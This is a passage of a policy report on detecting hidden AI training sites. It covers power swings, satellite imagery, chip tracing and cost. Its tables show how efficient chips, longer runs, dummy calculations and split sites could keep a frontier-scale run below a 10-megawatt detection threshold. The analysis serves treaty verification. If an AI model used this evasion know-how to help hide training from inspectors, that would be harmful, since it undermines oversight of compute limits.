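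A 10-megawatt site holds about 7,700 H100s in 960 servers. If each server's draw fell from 7.8 kilowatts in training to 1.8 at idle, the site's load would drop by 5.8 megawatts within moments. At a 1-megawatt site, the drop would be about 0.6 megawatts. The swing is a similar share of the total at any size, but a smaller swing is harder to distinguish from changes in other loads on the same line.

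Detecting these power swings requires frequent measurements. If all the servers at the 10-megawatt site idled for ten seconds, a meter that records one average every 15 minutes would show a change of only 0.6%. The operator's own equipment can capture the full swing, and so can a utility with a fast recorder at the substation that serves the site. Grid operators' phasor measurement units take tens of readings a second, but most are installed on high-voltage lines, where a small site's swings mix with everyone else's. Thermal satellites can't detect the swings because metal and coolant change temperature too slowly.

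Rapid power swings are therefore mainly useful when a verifier already suspects a site and can check it with the utility's help. Even then, they would only suggest training, because arc furnaces and large motors also cause sudden changes in load. Steady power doesn't rule out training either, because dummy calculations like Meta's smooth out the swings. Reinforcement learning may also produce a different pattern, since the chips that generate answers don't have to work in sync.

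### How detection changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten combine these methods into an assessment of four sizes of facility, at about 1 kilowatt per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellite photographs | Electricity records | If a state conceals the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Very large load | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Noticeable, but many businesses have similar loads | May go undetected |
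| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Common among mid-sized businesses | Harder still to find |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive feature | Lost among a very large number of customers | Harder still to find |

Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images and can show a building from the side, but they show only the outside. Taking them also requires access to the country's airspace, which a government with something to hide can refuse.

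Chip ownership records provide another check on hidden capacity. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This is a loose limit on hidden sites, because a million chips could fill ten facilities of 100,000 each.

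The authors warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, by Clymer. It shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't rule out detecting smaller facilities. They add that smaller facilities may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research. This is plausible, since an agency can combine better images with informants, intercepted messages and purchase records. But it doesn't give a verifier a lower threshold to rely on, because nobody outside the agencies can test those abilities.

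The figure also bases a power limit on a chip from 2022. Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment regardless of how much computing the chips inside can do. The next table shows how much computing other chips can do within 10 megawatts, based on their speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Chips in a 10 MW site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
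| Nvidia GB200 | 4,500 | 11,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 35,000 |

A 10-megawatt site can have nearly 15 times as much computing capacity with Rubin GPUs as with Huawei's newest chips, yet satellite photographs may show little difference. With Rubin GPUs, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s needs 2.9 megawatts, slightly less than the power capacity of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

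## The smallest site for a given budget

The compute budget mostly determines whether an operator can bring a run below the 10-megawatt detection threshold by combining a longer run with more efficient chips.

The next table covers five budgets. The first two are the legal thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Many well-known models from 2025 fall between them. Epoch AI estimates 3.4×10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, more speculatively, 5×10^25 for Claude Sonnet 4. The third is the budget of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. The fourth is 10^27, the level above which two proposed agreements would ban training. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used about that much. The fifth, 5×10^27, is what the largest run would use today if growth had stayed on trend.

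The power figures are this report's own calculations, using the formulas from the baseline and a utilisation of 40%. The H100s train in 16-bit arithmetic at 10^15 FLOP per second and draw 1.3 kilowatts of facility power each, which matches the 130 megawatts that Scher and Thiergart give for 100,000 H100s. The efficient chips train in 8-bit arithmetic, at 2×10^15 FLOP per second and 0.57 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 0.57 kilowatts comes from Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha campus in late 2028, with 30% added for cooling and electrical losses.

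| Budget (FLOP) | Chips | Power over 100 days | Over one year | Over two years | Run duration at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | H100, 16-bit | 3.8 MW | 1.0 MW | 0.5 MW | 38 days |
| 10^25 | Efficient, 8-bit | 0.8 MW | 0.2 MW | 0.1 MW | 8 days |
| 10^26 | H100, 16-bit | 38 MW | 10 MW | 5.2 MW | 1.0 years |
| 10^26 | Efficient, 8-bit | 8.2 MW | 2.3 MW | 1.1 MW | 82 days |
| 5×10^26 | H100, 16-bit | 188 MW | 52 MW | 26 MW | 5.2 years |
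| 5×10^26 | Efficient, 8-bit | 41 MW | 11 MW | 5.6 MW | 14 months |
| 10^27 | H100, 16-bit | 376 MW | 103 MW | 52 MW | 10 years |
| 10^27 | Efficient, 8-bit | 82 MW | 23 MW | 11 MW | 27 months |
| 5×10^27 | H100, 16-bit | 1,880 MW | 515 MW | 258 MW | 52 years |
| 5×10^27 | Efficient, 8-bit | 412 MW | 113 MW | 56 MW | 11 years |

A run at the EU threshold always needs less than 10 megawatts if it lasts 100 days or more. A 10-megawatt site would take a year to complete a 10^26 FLOP run with H100s, but less than three months with more efficient chips.

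Grok 4's budget is the hardest case to judge. At 10 megawatts, the run would take five years on H100s, and if a run would take more than about three years, it makes more sense to wait for better chips. On efficient chips it would take 14 months. That is too slow for a company racing competitors, which has reason to finish within about eight months, but an operator without competitors could accept it, and might accept 27 months for 10^27 FLOP. A run of 5×10^27 FLOP would take 11 years, which nobody would plan, so it is out of reach for a single site of this size.

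More efficient hardware is on sale than the efficient case assumes. Google's newest Omaha building needs about 0.9 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, but Nvidia's Rubin chips need only 0.28 on paper. A 10-megawatt site with Rubin GPUs could complete a run with Grok 4's compute budget in about seven months, a 10^27 FLOP run in 14 months and a 5×10^27 FLOP run in just under six years. At 30% utilisation, the Grok 4-sized run would take nine months.

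### The largest run a 10-megawatt site can finish

The same calculation gives the largest budget that fits within 10 megawatts in a given time.

| Run duration | H100, 16-bit | Efficient, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 2.7×10^25 FLOP | 1.2×10^26 FLOP |
| Eight months | 6.5×10^25 FLOP | 3.0×10^26 FLOP |
| One year | 9.7×10^25 FLOP | 4.4×10^26 FLOP |
| Two years | 1.9×10^26 FLOP | 8.9×10^26 FLOP |
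| Three years | 2.9×10^26 FLOP | 1.3×10^27 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working. For satellite searches, they put it at a facility size of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 10 megawatts. The table converts that power into FLOP. If runs last no longer than a year, the breaking point is about 10^26 FLOP for an operator with H100s and over four times that for one with efficient chips.

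The stricter proposals set their bans well below both figures. The draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, which a 10-megawatt site with H100s could reach in four days. Such a ban would have to rely on chip registries and inspections, which the draft treaty also includes. Satellite monitoring would work much better for a ban at 10^27 FLOP, but that ban would allow models larger than almost any developers have trained so far.

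Limits on computing speed have the same problem. *A Narrow Path* would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second. A site running at that limit in 8-bit arithmetic would draw 6.5 megawatts with H100s or 2.9 with efficient chips. An operator with the efficient chips could exceed the limit more than threefold before the site drew 10 megawatts. The limit in *Keep the Future Human* is ten times as high, so a site that broke it would draw at least 29 megawatts with efficient chips, enough for satellite images to reveal it.

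### How firm these durations are

Most of the uncertainty is about how well the operator runs the site. At the Apertus team's 21% utilisation, which accounts for failures and downtime, a training run with Grok 4's compute budget would take 26 months instead of 14 on efficient chips at 10 megawatts.

The detection threshold refers to a site's power capacity, while the table gives average power. If a site averages 80% of its capacity, a run has to last 25% longer to keep the capacity at 10 megawatts, so a 14-month run would take 17 months. The efficient case already accounts for part of this difference because it starts from Epoch AI's estimates of capacity.

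Reinforcement learning could make a larger difference. If it accounts for half the FLOP, the chips have to run between 1.6 and 4 times as long, and Grok 4's budget takes between 22 months and four and a half years. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still take only 4 to 11 months. A 10-megawatt site with efficient chips could therefore have trained any one of Anthropic's 2026 models that took less than 10^26 FLOP in under a year, though it couldn't have done the experiments that led to them in the same time.

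The type of chip matters at least as much as any of this. An operator limited to Huawei's Ascend 950DT would need more than eight years at 10 megawatts to reach Grok 4's compute budget, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

### If the detection threshold is 3 or 30 megawatts

The test behind the 10-megawatt threshold missed no site larger than 3.2 megawatts, so a better search might find sites as small as 3 megawatts. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden state facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 megawatts. A threshold of 30 megawatts is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

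| Budget and chips | Duration at 3 MW | At 10 MW | At 30 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, H100 | 3.4 years | 1.0 years | 4 months |
| 10^26 FLOP, efficient | 9 months | 82 days | 27 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP, H100 | 17 years | 5.2 years | 21 months |
| 5×10^26 FLOP, efficient | 3.8 years | 14 months | 4.5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP, efficient | 7.5 years | 27 months | 9 months |
| 5×10^27 FLOP, efficient | 38 years | 11 years | 3.8 years |

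If the detection threshold were 3 megawatts, a run with Grok 4's budget would take more than three years on the efficient chips below that threshold, although Rubin GPUs could still finish it in just under two. Reliable detection at 3 megawatts instead of 10 would therefore offset most of what an operator gains by moving from H100s to efficient chips. If the threshold were 30 megawatts, even a company in a race could do the run below it.

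### Which lever matters at each budget

The efficient chips cut power by a factor of 4.6 compared with H100s. A factor of 2 comes from 8-bit arithmetic and a factor of 2.3 from better hardware and cooling. Lengthening a run from 100 days to eight months cuts power by a factor of 2.4. An operator with H100s would have to train for 15 months to draw as little power as a 100-day run on the efficient chips.

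| Budget | Cut needed to bring a 100-day H100 run to 10 MW | What achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | None | Already at 3.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.8-fold | Efficient chips, or a run of one year |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 19-fold | Efficient chips and a run of 14 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 38-fold | Efficient chips and a run of 27 months |
| 5×10^27 FLOP | 188-fold | No practical combination of the two |

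Efficient chips matter most at 10^26 FLOP, because they are enough by themselves to keep the site small and the run still takes less than 100 days. At Grok 4's budget, efficient chips and a longer run contribute about equally to shrinking the site, and above it most of the reduction has to come from a longer run. Restricting access to efficient chips is therefore most useful to a verifier between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, where it lengthens a run from months to years.

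At 5×10^27 FLOP, an operator would do better to wait for training methods that need less computing. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 5.6×10^26 FLOP could match the original model after two years. On the efficient chips, that run would take 15 months at 10 megawatts, so waiting and training would together take a little over three years instead of 11. In Rahman's modelling, an operator could also split a run among sites too small for these sensors, though the run would be less efficient. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn more generally in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such training is harder to detect.

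### What the chips would cost

Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, excluding the server. Nvidia's GB200 gives 1.76 times as much performance per dollar, or about $14,800 per H100-equivalent. The later GB300 looks cheaper, at about $11,000, but Epoch AI's measure appears to count the chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which an 8-bit run can't use.

Complete racks cost a similar amount. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports prices of up to $8.8 million per rack, or about $14,000 per H100-equivalent.

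The table shows the cost of several ways to carry out a training run with Grok 4's compute budget. Costs for the efficient chips are based on the price of the GB200, although the GB200 needs more power.

| Site | Run duration | Chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 188 MW | 100 days | 145,000 | $3.8 billion |
| H100s, 52 MW | 1 year | 40,000 | $1.0 billion |
| H100s, 10 MW | 5.2 years | 7,700 | $200 million |
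| Efficient chips, 41 MW | 100 days | 72,000 H100-equivalents | $1.1 billion |
| Efficient chips, 10 MW | 14 months | 17,500 H100-equivalents | $260 million |
| Rubin GPUs, 10 MW | 7 months | 4,000 GPUs | Up to $490 million, with racks |

A small site is much cheaper because it uses the same chips for longer. Its cost depends only on its size, so the 10-megawatt site costs $260 million whether it trains a model with 10^26 FLOP or 10^27. Only operators who buy their chips save money this way, because renters pay for about the same number of chip-hours however long the run takes.

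The building and its equipment add to the cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center, including its servers. At the same cost per megawatt, a site with 10 megawatts of facility power would cost around $380 million. The real figure could well be higher, because costs don't fall in exact proportion to size.

Electricity is a minor expense. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's cost model, H100s would use $38 million of electricity (450 gigawatt-hours) to complete Grok 4's compute budget, and the efficient chips would use $8 million (99 gigawatt-hours).

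Neither the cost nor the supply of chips would stop a government or a large technology company. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in three months of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The 17,500 H100-equivalents for a 10-megawatt site are less than one day of those shipments. But $260 million is far more than most universities or start-ups can spend on chips.

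### A fixed budget and a moving frontier

Better chips cut the power needed for a fixed budget by about 29% a year, or by 37% at the faster rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite. The largest runs are nonetheless using more power. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in August 2025 that the peak power of these runs would grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

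The forecast divides the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and in run duration:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

The forecasters assumed that compute would keep growing about 4.2-fold a year (interval 3.6 to 4.9). They assumed efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year, with the upper figure including a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years. They expected runs to get only 10–20% longer each year, because many already exceeded 100 days. A simulation sampling from these ranges gave median power growth of 2.6-fold a year. Power grew 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, when runs were lengthening faster, so the low end of the forecast continues the historical trend.

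The table compares the two trends. The fixed-budget trend starts with H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and uses the forecast's range for efficiency. The largest-run trend starts at 80 megawatts, the value of EPRI's trend line at the beginning of 2025. Grok 3 was already well above that line, at 150 megawatts.

| Start of year | 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 38 MW | 80 MW |
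| 2026 | 25–28 MW | 180–230 MW |
| 2027 | 16–21 MW | 390–670 MW |
| 2028 | 11–16 MW | 850–1,950 MW |
| 2029 | 7–12 MW | 1,900–5,700 MW |
| 2030 | 5–9 MW | 4,100–16,400 MW |

By 2030, the run at the legal threshold needs less than 10 megawatts even if chips improve at the slower rate, while the largest run needs around a thousand times as much. The estimates in the middle column are conservative for an operator who can buy the newest hardware, because on paper Rubin GPUs could already do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on about 4 megawatts.

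A small site could not complete the run in the last row in any plausible amount of time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts of GB200 chips could do 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's compute budget, in about 100 days. At 10 megawatts, the same chips would need more than 270 years.

The record for the largest single site has so far grown in line with the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at these sites has improved by a little over 40% a year, close to the trend for leading chips.

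Known construction plans suggest that the largest site's power will grow more slowly from here. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have the most IT power in 2028, at 2,263 megawatts. That would be 2.2 times the IT power of today's largest site in about a year and a half, compared with 3.5 times if it doubled every ten months. Epoch AI leaves out projects that haven't started construction, but few of those are likely to open by then, because it finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

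The forecast for single training runs is more doubtful. It implies that the largest run in December 2026 will draw 360 to 620 megawatts. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 on 100,000 GB200 chips, that run drew about 220 megawatts. EPRI also cites Anthropic's 2025 prediction that frontier runs would need 5 gigawatts by 2027, which looks far too high now that most of the company's own models take less than 10^26 FLOP. Even if compute keeps growing, power use may not grow as forecast, since Epoch AI says developers may not be able to obtain that much electricity by 2030, especially at the upper end of the range.

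Even if the largest training run in 2028 needed only half the power forecast, it would still need more than 400 megawatts, far above the 40–75 megawatts at which even free thermal satellite images should show a site. Outside researchers are also finding more of the large sites. Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025 and an estimated 44% in September 2026, partly because Epoch AI expanded the project. But a large data center can run many jobs at once, as Epoch AI points out, so an outsider watching a gigawatt campus still can't tell whether it is doing one large training run or many small ones.

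A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore gets harder to police from outside every year, even as the leading companies' sites become more visible. The number of runs above the threshold also grows. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, and projected in May 2025 that there would be more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers would train many of these openly at large sites, but by then any of them could be trained at a site that satellites may miss.

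Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on chip supply to be more durable than the search for hidden sites. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. If inspectors tracked every new chip from these factories to a monitored data center, the search would only have to cover chips that already existed when the agreement began. That stock is large, however, and the million or so untraced chips, if all were H100s, would fill well over a hundred 10-megawatt sites.
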